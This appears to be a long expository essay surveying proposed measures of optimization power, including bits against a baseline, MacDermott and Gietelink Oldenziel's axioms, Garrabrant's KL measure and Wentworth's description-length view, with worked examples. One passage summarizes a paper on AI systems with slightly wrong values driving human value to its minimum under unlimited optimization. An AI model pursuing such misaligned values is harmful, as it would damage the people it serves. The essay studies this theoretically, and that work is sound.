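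The passenger doesn't have to forget anything if the agent comes as a surprise. In a commenter's example, someone climbs a hill expecting a natural forest and finds a grid of suburban houses. The climber's earlier beliefs about the hilltop didn't include builders, so they can serve as the baseline. This works only once, because the climber will expect houses on the next visit. The commenter added that people have little trouble imagining a known optimizer away. Demski agreed, but doubted that anyone could describe the procedure in satisfying mathematics without some kind of agent detector. He offered no proof, but nobody in the exchange produced a procedure that works without one, so the burden seems to be on those who want to use the score to discover agents.

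The commenter suggested comparing what a system did with the average of everything it could have done. That average would include the agent's actual behaviour, but all the other possible trajectories would dilute it, so nothing would need to be removed. However, we would need a weight for every possible trajectory, and equal weights would again depend on how finely we divided the trajectories.

Demski's alternative uses the observer's honest beliefs as the baseline. Suppose the passenger imagines trying to reach the airport himself. He would go left at a junction, but he learns that the driver would go right if she were trying to reach the airport. If he would then go right too, and would defer to her in this way whatever she chose, he "control-endorses" her as pursuing that goal, and on this definition he therefore sees her as an agent.

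This avoids the problem of forgetting, but it gives a yes-or-no answer rather than a number of bits. Demski hoped to recover degrees by asking whose choice we would still follow after learning someone else's. A commenter showed that this doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose we have to guess how a hidden coin landed. Yvonne gets it wrong a quarter of the time, Zoe gets it wrong one time in a hundred, and Xavier says only whether Zoe has made a mistake. (The names are added here.) We would follow Yvonne over Xavier and Zoe over Yvonne. But given only Zoe's and Xavier's answers, we would go against Zoe whenever Xavier reported a mistake.

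Another commenter objected that a strong chess player would never endorse a weaker player's moves, so the weaker player wouldn't count as an agent. Demski proposed judging weaker agents from the perspective of an observer with less time, memory or data. We then have to decide how much less the observer has, which is much like choosing a level of ordinary competence.

### Intervening on a causal model

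A causal model might seem to provide the missing procedure. Such a model lists variables and specifies how each depends on the others. An intervention sets one variable directly, overriding its usual causes, and the variables that depend on it change accordingly. To get the driver's baseline, we would replace her choice at each junction with a coin toss and leave the roads and the car unchanged. The model then gives a 1/256 chance of arrival, even if the passenger knows where she wants to go.

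Replacing the driver's turns with a coin toss makes "forgetting the driver while keeping everything else" precise, which answers part of Demski's objection. But we chose to intervene on the turns because we already suspected that the driver was the agent. We also chose the coin toss as the baseline, when we could have used a parked car.

Intervening on each part of the model in turn wouldn't single out the agent. If we replaced the engine's output with random noise, the car would almost never arrive, so the engine would get a high score. So would the fuel pump and perhaps a bridge along the way. Like Filan's liver, these parts are necessary for the result but don't steer towards it.

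We would need a second test to separate the driver from things like the bridge. We could change where the roads lead and see what else changes. The driver would take different turns if she knew about the new layout, while the bridge would stay where it is. This test resembles a definition mentioned by a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, that agents are "moved by reasons". The commenter thought that gradient descent might meet this definition too. An intervention can therefore escape the circularity if we first identify the agent with something like this second test. The number of bits then measures what we have identified, as Demski said it should.

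### A fully informed observer

Garrett Baker, the commenter who worried about the programmer with complete knowledge of an algorithm, extended the objection. "If you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer", he wrote, because nothing will surprise you. He compared the measure to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. He doubted that anyone could build an atomic theory on that definition, even if it worked.

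Alex Altair, who was drafting a series of posts on optimization, had already pointed out that the surprise is calculated by assuming there is no optimizer, which the observer need not believe. He then separated the measure of optimization from its definition. He said optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, and the number of bits measures how much optimization there is. Similarly, we can measure an object's length without defining an object as something that has a length.

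Another commenter was not satisfied, because length seems to belong to the object, while probabilities seem to depend on who assigns them. The commenter's example was getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If we count all possible states equally, the taco scores the same in both places. To capture the difference, the baseline must make a taco likely in Berkeley, say with a chance of 1/2 (1 bit), and unlikely in the desert, say one in a million (about 20 bits). The commenter called finding this default distribution "the entire problem, basically", because working out those probabilities means working out how hard it is to get a taco in each place, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

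One reply was to replace beliefs with a controlled experiment. An experimenter sets up a messy room and records what happens with the robot in it, then sets the room up the same way and records what happens without the robot. We could do this for the driver too. In 10,000 trips by coin-tossing cars, about 39 would reach the airport. This baseline would be the same for all observers, whatever they knew about the driver, which largely answers Baker.

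It doesn't answer the complaint about the taco, because we still have to choose the experiment. If the room starts out the same in every trial and follows deterministic laws, then without the robot it will end up tidy either every time or never. The robot scores 0 bits in the first case and infinitely many in the second. To get 11 bits, something has to vary between trials, such as who visits the room or how messy it is at the start, and we have to decide how much it varies.

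In a different reply, a commenter looked for an objective sign of optimization that needs no baseline. An ice cube has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of liquid water, so the commenter, who was still working through the mathematics, tentatively suggested that a system might be objectively optimized when the complexity of its state falls. But overwriting a disk full of photographs with zeros lowers its complexity whether or not anyone wanted to lose them. We need a preference ordering to tell whether this was a success, and we still need a baseline to measure the success in bits by its improbability.

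The dispute also extends to which things an observer recognizes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses MEG, a later measure of how much better than chance we can predict an agent's choices by assuming a goal. A mouse in a grid with no cheese has zero MEG for cheese. The paper also considers a mouse that supposedly collects black holes, and argues that whether we call it goal-directed depends on our ontology, the kinds of things we take to exist. A baseline over outcomes has the same limitation, since we can't give an outcome a probability until we have included it in our description of the world.

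### Conclusions that hold for every baseline

Some conclusions don't require us to pick one baseline. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask when an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the world by human standards. They define an optimizer as a function that takes an amount of power k, a value function g and an initial distribution p over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. With zero power, it returns p unchanged. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and the probability eventually concentrates on states where g is close to its highest possible value.

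One of their examples, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. We can apply it to the driver by giving the airport a value of 1 and everywhere else 0. At k = 5.54, the odds of arriving go up by a factor of 255. Starting from the coin-tosser's 1/256, the chance of arrival rises to 1/2. Starting from the ordinary driver's 1/2, it rises to 255/256. The same k therefore produces very different results from different baselines, although both chances approach 1 as k increases. (This k is not a number of bits, and it changes if we rescale the values.)

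Cross and colleagues rely on that limit. They call an AI's values catastrophic only if unlimited optimization drives expected human value down to its minimum from every initial distribution, and for every optimizer that fits their definition, so they don't have to decide what the world would have been like without the AI. The limit doesn't apply to a driver of limited skill on a single trip, so the driver's score depends on the initial distribution we choose.

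Even their paper gives states equal weight at another point. In its simplest model, developers accept an AI if it disagrees with humans about no more than a set share of the states. In one example, a railway junction has four possible states, one of them a crash. If the limit is 1/4, an AI that values the crash most but agrees with humans about the other three states passes, because it disagrees about only 1/4 of the states. If we list three kinds of crash separately, the same AI disagrees about 3 of 6 states and fails, though an AI that values only one kind of crash this way still passes.

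## Measures that count how much better an outcome is

Optimization power depends only on a preference ordering, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. As a result, it can rank an action above one with higher expected utility. *Optimisation Measures* (Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes, equally likely under the baseline, whose utilities are 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the outcome worth 3. The other produces the outcome worth 4 or the one worth 0, with equal probability. The first action has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but it scores only 0.58 bits, because the baseline does at least as well two times in three. The second scores 1.58 bits half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.79 bits.

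Averaging bits is the same calculation as averaging utilities, but with 0, 3 and 4 replaced by 0, 0.58 and 1.58. This moves the middle outcome from three quarters of the way between worst and best, where the agent's utilities place it, to little more than a third of the way.

Stuart Armstrong had a similar worry about AI in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). He wrote that an AI is not one to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. One commenter called this a feature of the measure, since it shows that little improvement is possible in that direction. Another imagined a problem whose solutions have values between 0 and 1, with half of them worth at least 0.99. The first bit of optimization power guarantees a value of at least 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. This is a fair defence if we want to know how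 rare a solution is, but it doesn't help with the sure 3 and the gamble, where the action with more bits is worse.

### Adding utility to the formula

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried a repair in their earlier post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Instead of asking how much of the baseline's probability lies on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, they asked how much of its expected utility comes from them. The zero point of utility is arbitrary, so they measured every utility from that of the worst outcome, w:

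score(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all y ].

Changing the units of utility or adding a constant doesn't affect this score, but the score makes the original problem worse. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the second worst always scores 0 bits. The sure 3 therefore scores 0 bits, while the gamble scores 0.40. The repair was meant to give the middle of three outcomes more credit when it is nearly as good as the best, but that outcome scores 0 wherever it lies between the other two.

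The score also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Suppose we add a fourth outcome with a utility of −100 and zero probability under the baseline and both actions. The middle outcome's score rises from 0 to 0.57 bits and the best outcome's from 0.81 to 1.56. By the formula, adding an impossible disaster pushes the score up, towards ordinary optimization power, although *Towards Measures of Optimisation* warns that it can make the score arbitrarily low. The score rises because, if the disaster is bad enough, all the real outcomes are about equally far above the worst one, so the size of the differences between them hardly affects the score. The repair is unreliable in either case, because anyone can undo it by adding a bad enough impossible outcome.

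A commenter proposed measuring utilities from what would happen if we did nothing. The reply was that this means dividing by zero, because utilities measured from the baseline's own average add up to zero.

Altair had tried to include utility a decade earlier, in *mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012). He imagined two optimizers that achieve equally good worlds, each with the same share of possible worlds ranked above it. The second optimizer seems less impressive if the better worlds it missed are much better than those the first missed, and more impressive if the worse worlds it avoided are much worse, even though the ranking is the same in every case.

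He wanted a measure that is positive while expected utility is rising and negative while it is falling. He also wanted constant optimization power to make expected utility grow exponentially, on the grounds that optimizers improve themselves and so get better and better returns. This led him to divide the rate at which expected utility changes by its absolute size. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel adapt the ratio to compare an action with a baseline:

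(E_q[u] − E_p[u]) / |E_p[u]|.

Here p is the baseline, q is the distribution of outcomes that the action produces, and E_p[u] and E_q[u] are the expected utilities under each. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the baseline averages 7/3, so the sure 3 scores 0.29 and the gamble scores −0.14, which is the right order. But adding a constant to every utility changes the scores, even though the agent's preferences stay the same. Adding 10 lowers the score of the sure 3 to 0.05, and subtracting 2 raises it to 2.

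Altair saw this and suggested that utility might have a natural zero after all. An optimizer without resources can't do anything, so perhaps that state is worth 0. A commenter replied that Altair was confusing the utility of the present state with the resources for increasing utility later. The commenter thought that if we need a zero, it might be the utility of the world without the agent. That would again mean dividing by zero in the adapted ratio. The commenter also rejected the demand for exponential growth, arguing that expected utility should grow exponentially only when optimization power does too.

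Dividing by a standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average, works better. One commenter under Altair's post proposed using the standard deviation of expected utility across the agent's options, and another under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed that of utility under the baseline. In the three-outcome case, the second version gives the sure 3 a score of 0.39 and the gamble −0.20, whatever the units or the zero point. Impossible disasters don't affect these scores, but a one-in-a-million chance of −1,000,000 would raise the standard deviation from 1.7 to about 1,000 and cut the score of the sure 3 to less than 0.002. The commenter who proposed this version also advised giving up on bits for any measure that includes utility, because utilities can have a distribution of any shape.

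### Six requirements

In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed the properties a measure OP(p, q, u) should have, rather than adjusting formulas further. They assumed a finite number of outcomes. In the table, r is the distribution produced by another action.

| Requirement | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | OP is continuous in p, q and u | Tiny changes in probabilities or utilities don't make the score jump |
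| Invariance under scaling | OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for α > 0 | The units of utility don't matter |
| Invariance under translation | OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) | The zero point of utility doesn't matter |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | If E_q[u] = E_p[u], then OP(p, q, u) = 0 | Doing as well as the baseline on average scores nothing |
| Strict monotonicity | If E_q[u] > E_r[u], then OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) | An action with higher expected utility scores higher |
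| Linearity | OP(p, λq + (1−λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1−λ)OP(p, r, u) for λ from 0 to 1 | Choosing between two actions at random scores the weighted average of their scores |

Linearity means that each outcome has its own score and an action's score is the average over its outcomes. This preserves the analogy with information theory, in which each message has its own number of bits and a source's entropy is the average.

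They added an informal seventh requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". The invented disaster is an example of what they meant by weird. An interesting measure should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly, as entropy does for probability. A measure that only restates expected utility would not meet this requirement.

Optimization power satisfies both invariances and linearity but fails the other three formal requirements. The comparison between the sure 3 and the gamble shows that it violates strict monotonicity. It fails the fourth requirement because the baseline's own average is above zero unless all its outcomes are tied. It also fails continuity at ties. If the middle outcome's utility rises gradually from 3 to 4, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits until the two tie, when its score drops to 0.58 bits.

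The six requirements also need an exception for an agent that is indifferent to everything. Suppose an action beats the baseline, and we repeatedly halve all the utilities. By the second requirement, the score never changes. But the utilities approach zero, where every outcome is equally good and the score must be 0 by the fourth requirement, so the score can't be continuous there. We lose little by excluding indifferent agents, since they have no goal to measure.

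### Proposition 1

With that exception, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's Proposition 1 states that a measure satisfies all six requirements exactly when it has the form

OP(p, q, u) = E_q[v], where v = (u − E_p[u]) / s.

The function v is the agent's utility function, shifted so that its average under the baseline is 0 and then divided by a positive scale s. The scale may depend on p and u, but it must vary continuously with them, grow in proportion when we multiply the utilities by a positive constant, and stay the same when we add a constant to them. One such scale is the difference between the best and worst utilities. Another is the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, provided that utility varies under the baseline.

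The proof starts from linearity. Any action is a random mixture of actions with guaranteed outcomes, so its score is the average of their scores. If we write v(x) for the score of an action that guarantees x, every action scores E_q[v]. By strict monotonicity, v then ranks all gambles in the same order as u. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result behind measuring utility with lotteries, shows that two utility functions rank all gambles the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The fourth requirement, that the baseline scores 0, fixes the constant. The two invariances then ensure that v depends on the agent's preferences and not on the numbers used to represent them. For the converse, we can check that the formula meets each of the six requirements.

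In the three-outcome case, the sure 3 beats the baseline by 2/3 of a unit of utility and the gamble falls short of it by 1/3. Every measure that meets the six requirements therefore gives the sure 3 a positive score and the gamble a negative score half as large. In this case, the measures can differ only in their unit.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concede that a scale with a subtle dependence on p and u might still produce something interesting, but they call the proposition moderately strong evidence that it won't. The scale doesn't depend on q, so when we compare actions in the same situation, it multiplies every action's score by the same number. Such a scale could therefore only help us compare agents with different goals or baselines.

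We could, for instance, choose the scale on the airport trip so that a driver who is certain to arrive scores the usual 8 bits. The coin-tosser would then score 0, a driver who arrives half the time just under 4, and one who never arrives −0.03. These scores resemble optimization power with its zero corrected, but if we apply the same rule to many outcomes, always giving the best one its ordinary number of bits, the score jumps again whenever another outcome ties for best.

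Shannon also required the information in two independent events to add up, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought a similar rule for optimization was the most promising thing to study next. Optimization power obeys this rule in simple cases, such as achieving two independent goals at once. But no measure of the form in Proposition 1 can obey it in general, at least if the total utility is the sum of the two tasks' utilities. The joint problem has only one scale, which would have to equal each task's own scale. Doubling the first task's utilities doubles its scale but leaves the second task's scale unchanged, so the joint scale can't always equal both.

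### The least change that would do as well

If all six requirements together lead back to expected utility, one of them has to go. Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure without linearity, which *Optimisation Measures* presents. It starts with a notion of disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the world from the baseline, regardless of anyone's goals. An action's optimization is then the least disturbance that would have done at least as well on average. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the score of an action that beats the baseline is

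OP(p, q, u) = min D(p‖p′), taken over all distributions p′ with E_{p′}[u] ≥ E_q[u].

The closest distribution that does as well as a certain 3 gives the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. It also averages 3, and its divergence is only 0.14 bits. Making the middle outcome certain changes the world much more, but most of that change is, in the post's phrase, "wasted motion".

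An action that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. The size of that score is the least disturbance needed to turn q into something as good as the baseline. The gamble on 0 or 4 scores −0.02 bits, so Garrabrant's measure ranks it below the sure 3.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters a great deal here. Suppose there are only two outcomes, good and bad, and the baseline gives the good one a chance of 1/8. An action that raises this to 1/2 scores

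D(p‖q) = 1/8 · log₂ (1/4) + 7/8 · log₂ (7/4) ≈ 0.46 bits

in the direction printed in the post. In the reverse direction it scores

D(q‖p) = 1/2 · log₂ 4 + 1/2 · log₂ (4/7) ≈ 0.60 bits.

| Chance of the good outcome | Printed direction | Reverse direction | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1/4 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 3/4 | 1.26 | 1.49 | 2.25 |
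| 99% | 5.27 | 2.89 | 2.97 |
| Certain | infinite | 3 | 3 |

The printed direction counts the extra bits needed to code the baseline's outcomes with a code built for the improved world, which is infinite if the improved world has no bad outcomes. Any agent that is certain to get the best outcome therefore scores infinitely many bits, unless the baseline was certain to get it too. This makes the measure a poor one for agents meant to be reliable, since a driver who never fails to reach the airport gets the same score as someone who guarantees that a fair coin lands heads.

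The reverse direction counts the extra bits for coding the improved world's outcomes with the baseline's code. A certain arrival at the airport then scores 8 bits, the same as its optimization power, and a driver who arrives half the time scores about 3. For anyone who wants Garrabrant's measure to extend Yudkowsky's, this is the better choice. It has costs, though. An action gets an infinite score if its expected utility is even slightly higher than the utility of the best outcome the baseline allows. Continuity also fails again at ties, since an agent certain to get the best of the three outcomes scores 1.58 bits until the middle one catches up, and then 0.58. (Only the formula for positive scores should change direction. If we reversed the negative one too, an agent certain to get the bad outcome would score minus infinity.)

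MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel claim that the printed version meets every formal requirement except linearity. The claim holds for actions that beat the baseline, but below the baseline strict monotonicity can fail. Suppose the outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 20, and the baseline has even odds of 0 and 20, so that it averages 10. An action that always gives 9 scores −0.14 bits. A gamble with a 60% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 20 has a lower expected utility, 8, but a higher score, −0.03 bits, because a small shift in its odds would raise its average to 10.

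A footnote in the post gives another score for bad results, intended for agents that deliberately work against a goal. The score is how much we would have to disturb the baseline to do at least as badly. It depends on q only through q's expected utility, so it ranks the sure 9 and the gamble correctly.

Without linearity, an action's score is no longer the average of its outcomes' scores. In the reverse direction, the certain good outcome scores 3 bits and the certain bad one −0.19, but an even chance of each scores 0.60, well below their average of 1.40. We can therefore score a driver's chances of arriving, but we can't split that score into a number of bits for each trip. The post suggests replacing linearity with convexity, under which a random choice between two actions scores no more than the average of their scores. Garrabrant's measure is already convex for actions that beat the baseline.

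### Disputing the requirements

The requirements are open to question. A commenter under *Optimisation Measures* considered someone who wants to maximize income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so strict monotonicity requires it to score higher, although the robbery seems harder. One reply accepted that we might want to measure difficulty, but suggested that people mainly want to credit useful optimization. Someone who robs banks without enjoying it or making much money is not very impressive as an optimizer, even if the robberies are difficult.

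The example counts equally against Yudkowsky's measure, which also gives the larger income a higher score and was not meant to measure effort. Another participant thought the fourth and fifth requirements could be dropped, but only if someone first explained what the measure was for.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disputed that the units of utility are meaningless. The commenter suspected that real systems don't always take the best action, but are more likely to take better ones. Such a system chooses the better of two actions more reliably when their utilities differ more, so the scale of utility shows how much the system "bothers" to optimize. This would justify dropping invariance under scaling, as John Wentworth's link between utility and code length does. Someone asked in reply where the scale would come from. We could perhaps estimate it from how often the system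 makes small and large mistakes, but then it would describe the system's reliability as well as its goals.

Altair's later view challenges any measure that counts how much better an outcome is. In his unfinished introduction to optimization, *Draft* (2023), the criterion is an ordering and "emphatically not a utility function". He measures a system's progress up the ordering by subtracting the earlier state's optimization power from the later one's. With eight equally likely states, moving from the fourth best to the second best is 1 bit, moving back is −1 bit, and staying put is 0. The bits for successive steps add up to the bits for the whole move. In the three-outcome case, however, moving from 0 to 3 counts for 0.58 bits, while the smaller move from 3 to 4 counts for a full bit.

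Altair accepts this because he thinks utility belongs to agents, a special kind of optimizer. Suppose five states run from A, the worst, to E, the best. One gamble gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. An agent choosing between them has to decide how much better E is than D. Neither gradient descent nor natural selection involves such a choice. Gradient descent just moves in whichever direction lowers a number, and natural selection only produces mutations, some of which die out. Altair was also working with deterministic systems, which have a single trajectory and so no gambles to compare.

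One commenter suggested that even a mindless process might have something like utilities. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, we could weight the holes accordingly. The commenter admitted that this would be somewhat circular, because we would be measuring the ball's behaviour against weights derived from how it usually behaves.

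*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that an ordering is not enough when outcomes depend on chance, as they do in nearly every environment we care about because we can observe so little of it. Averaging bits does settle Altair's choice. If the five states are equally likely under the baseline, the first option averages 1.02 bits and the second 1.39. But this means maximizing the expected value of a number attached to each state, which the ordering was meant to avoid. Maximizing average bits can also choose the wrong option for an agent with its own utilities, as it does with the sure 3 and the gamble.

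Time causes a similar difficulty even when no chance is involved. One system might reach a very good state and then decline, while another improves slowly. With only an ordering, we can compare their best, worst or median states but not their averages, and we have to choose when to stop watching. Altair commented that he never combines states along a trajectory, because the quality of the later states makes the earlier ones irrelevant. If an agent cares about having once been somewhere, its memory of the visit is part of the later state.

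An ordering of states and a baseline seem to be enough to measure optimization by a ball rolling into a valley, and it would be odd to ask how much the ball prefers the bottom. But a driver choosing between a fast road that might be closed and a slow one that is always open needs to know how much worse it is to arrive late. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a glossary from Altair's research group, distinguishes the two cases. It measures any optimizing system by how far it moves up the ordering and how long that takes, and adds bits when there is a probability distribution over the states. It adds expected utility only when an identifiable part of the system is doing the optimizing.

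## Expected utility as the code length of outcomes

Maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the length of the world's description in a code chosen to suit the goal. John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) derives this and illustrates it with Flint's example of builders turning piles of lumber into a house. The code describes outcomes, not the agent's behaviour, and is designed for a world that probably contains a house, so houses get short descriptions and piles of lumber get long ones.

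For example, suppose the code gives the finished house a probability of 1/2 and divides the other half equally among 1,024 ways for the lumber to lie on the site. Describing the house takes 1 bit and describing any of the piles takes 11, so the builders shorten the description by 10 bits. The reduction is the same if someone moves the lumber ten feet to the left before they start.

Here the builders change the world to fit a fixed code, whereas we normally choose a code to fit the world. Wentworth defines an optimizer as anything that takes the current settings of what it controls and returns settings that make the expected description of the world shorter, unless it is already as short as possible.

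### From utilities to code lengths

To build the code, we choose a positive scale α and give each outcome x the probability

P(x) = 2^(α·u(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^(α·u(y)) over all outcomes y.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The code length of x is then

L(x) = −log₂ P(x) = log₂ Z − α·u(x).

If the agent's action produces outcomes with distribution q, the expected code length is log₂ Z − α·E_q[u]. The agent can't change Z or α, so the action with the shortest expected code length is the one with the highest expected utility. We can also turn any code into a utility function by setting utility to minus the code length.

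For the earlier outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, with α = 1, Z is 1 + 8 + 16 = 25, and the code lengths are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The sure 3 takes 1.64 bits, which is 1 bit less than the average of 2.64 bits for the even gamble on 4 or 0. Its expected utility is also higher by 1.

The construction requires Z to be finite. It always is with finitely many outcomes, but it can be infinite otherwise. For example, if an agent gains one unit of utility per paperclip and there is no limit to the number of paperclips, then at α = 1 the sum is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which is infinite. If the agent instead loses one unit per paperclip, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and a world with n paperclips takes n + 1 bits to encode.

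We can partly fix the first case by capping the number of paperclips and then raising the cap. Every description grows without limit as the cap rises, but a world with seven paperclips always takes 3 fewer bits to describe than a world with four, so we can still compare them.

### Predictability and resemblance

The expected code length splits into two parts that are never negative:

expected length = H(q) + D(q‖P).

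The entropy H(q) is the average length of the outcomes under a code built for q, and the KL divergence D(q‖P) is the average extra length from using P's code instead. Wentworth interprets reducing H(q) as making the world more predictable and reducing D(q‖P) as making it resemble the target distribution P.

| What the action produces | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected length | Expected utility |
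|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 4 |
| The target distribution itself | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 | 3.52 |
| Always 3 | 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 3 |
| 4 or 0, with even odds | 1 | 1.64 | 2.64 | 2 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 0 |

The sure 3 and the gamble are equally far from the target, and the gamble has a longer expected description only because it is less predictable. Always getting the best outcome gives a shorter expected description than matching the target exactly.

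A reader of the post asked whether this is what people mean when they say that brains only try to predict the world, and if so, why we don't sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. The split suggests that we don't because, although a dark room has low entropy, its divergence is large if it is nothing like the target, as in the last row of the table.

If the agent can't change the entropy, it can only reduce the divergence by making the world look more like the target. Wentworth suggests that thermodynamics may provide such cases, and he also gives a trick for creating them. In his example, an agent chooses whether a coin or a die will determine the outcome. We redescribe the world so that the coin is always tossed and the die is always rolled, and both results are part of the world's state. The entropy is then the same whichever the agent chooses.

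The trick is valid, but it makes the divergence harder to interpret. To apply it to the sure 3 and the gamble, we toss the gamble's coin in both cases and include the result in the state. The entropy is now 1 bit for both, and the divergences are 1.64 and 2.64 bits, the same as the original code lengths. We have moved the whole code length into the divergence without learning anything more about the agent.

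### The arbitrary scale

The number of bits saved depends on α, so it does not by itself measure how strongly the agent pursues its goal. If the airport has a utility of 1 and everywhere else has a utility of 0, a coin-tossing driver has an expected utility of 1/256. Replacing that driver with one who is certain to arrive saves α × 255/256 bits, which is about 1 bit at α = 1, about 8 bits at α = 8 and nearly 100 bits at α = 100.

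The term log₂ Z cancels out of the saving, so listing more districts or routes makes no difference as long as the chance of arrival stays the same. This is an advantage over counting outcomes. But the saving depends on α, which we can't determine from anything about the driver. The saving nearly equals her optimization power only because we chose α = 8.

Wentworth recognized that each utility function has a family of codes, one for every α, which all recommend the same actions. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* bases an objection on this freedom. If we set α to 1, the extra bits one action saves over another equal its extra expected utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel accept that the equivalence is as strong as it could be, because both quantities put the actions on the same scale up to an added constant. But for that reason, code length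 can't measure optimization strength any better than expected utility can, and it fails their requirement that the units of utility shouldn't matter.

The target distribution also depends on the scale α, even when the passenger's preferences stay the same. With the 1,024 routes as outcomes, it gives the airport a probability of less than 1% at α = 1, about 50% at α = 8, and over 99.9% at α = 20. We therefore can't take any one of these targets as a description of the world the passenger wants, although Wentworth thinks the code gives a utility function a built-in meaning by showing what sort of world the agent is trying to bring about.

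The result is more useful for connecting coherence theorems to information theory. Coherence theorems show that an agent wastes resources if it doesn't act as though it had a utility function, and they usually count those resources in dollars. Wentworth hoped for versions in pure information theory, perhaps with negentropy, or order, as the universal resource. With such theorems, we could tell when something behaves like an expected utility maximizer, even if we can't tell from the code how strongly it does so.

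### Starting from probabilities

Ortega and Braun, in *A conversion between utility and information*, had earlier reached much the same formula from the opposite direction. They start with the probabilities of a system's possible histories and suppose that the more probable histories are the ones the system finds more desirable. Their rewards have to satisfy three axioms:

- The reward of an event is a real number.
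- The reward of two events together is the reward of the first plus the reward of the second given the first. Coffee and a croissant are worth the coffee plus whatever a croissant adds once you have had the coffee.
- One event has a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable.

The only functions that satisfy all three have the form r(x) = k·log Pr(x), where k is any positive constant. An event with probability 1 has a reward of 0, and every less probable event has a negative reward. With k = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the reward is minus the code length. Ortega and Braun use natural logarithms and set k to 1 by convention, since k only determines the units.

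Wentworth's problem seems to disappear, because once we choose a unit, the probabilities determine every reward. If a driver arrives 99 times in 100, arriving is worth 6.6 bits more than failing to arrive. If she arrives 999 times in 1,000, the difference is 10 bits.

This result depends on the third axiom, which is hard to accept when the agent might fail. If we take the probabilities from where trips actually end, the coin-tossing driver counts as having an 8-bit preference for missing the airport, and so does a driver who badly wants to get there but rarely finds the way.

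A second theorem starts with desirabilities instead and converts them into rewards by multiplying them by a positive constant α, which we are again free to choose, and adding another constant. Ortega and Braun call 1/α a temperature, because the probabilities have the same form as those of a physical system at that temperature. They state the theorem for any countable set of outcomes whose desirabilities have an upper limit, but it also requires the finite sum. For example, if infinitely many outcomes are equally desirable, their desirabilities have an upper limit, but no distribution can give them all the same probability.

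They then apply their rewards to an agent coupled to an environment. The agent's distribution includes its action probabilities and its predictions of what it will observe. The agent's expected reward is the negative of the expected code length of the actual interaction under this distribution, so it splits into entropy and divergence as above.

In one example, the agent watches a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and predicts the side it thinks more likely. At first it does not know the bias, and the first toss takes 1 bit to encode. As it learns, the divergence shrinks to zero, leaving an average of 0.47 bits per toss, which is the coin's entropy.

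The agent here earns its higher reward by adjusting its code to predict the coin better, not by affecting the coin. Wentworth's builders, by contrast, change the world to fit the code. The formula would give the same reward to an agent that learned the bias equally well and then always called the wrong side. Utility defined this way therefore measures how well an agent's expectations fit what happens, which is goal pursuit only if those expectations encode a goal.

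### What an observed bit is worth

An agent usually has to observe something before it can steer. To see how much observation helps, we can assign the agent a random target and calculate how many bits of information the outcome gives about that target. This measures the agent's control over which outcome occurs.

Suppose a lamp lights only when a switch's position matches the result of a hidden coin toss. Someone who hasn't seen the coin has no control over the lamp, because it lights half the time whatever she does. Seeing the coin gives her 1 bit of information and lets her turn the lamp on or off at will, which is 1 bit of control. It is natural to guess that one observed bit can never add more than one bit of control.

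A single observed bit can add any amount of control. Suppose a machine takes 1,000 binary digits. If the first digit matches a hidden coin toss, the machine displays the other 999. Otherwise it displays only zeros. An operator who has seen the coin can produce any display, which is 999 bits of control. An operator who hasn't seen it gets the display she wants half the time, which gives her about 500 bits. Seeing the coin therefore adds about 500 bits of control, and it would add more if the display were longer.

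Replacing the coin with a 50-digit password and the display with a million digits widens the gap. The operator has about a billionth of a bit of control per attempt without the password and a million bits with it.

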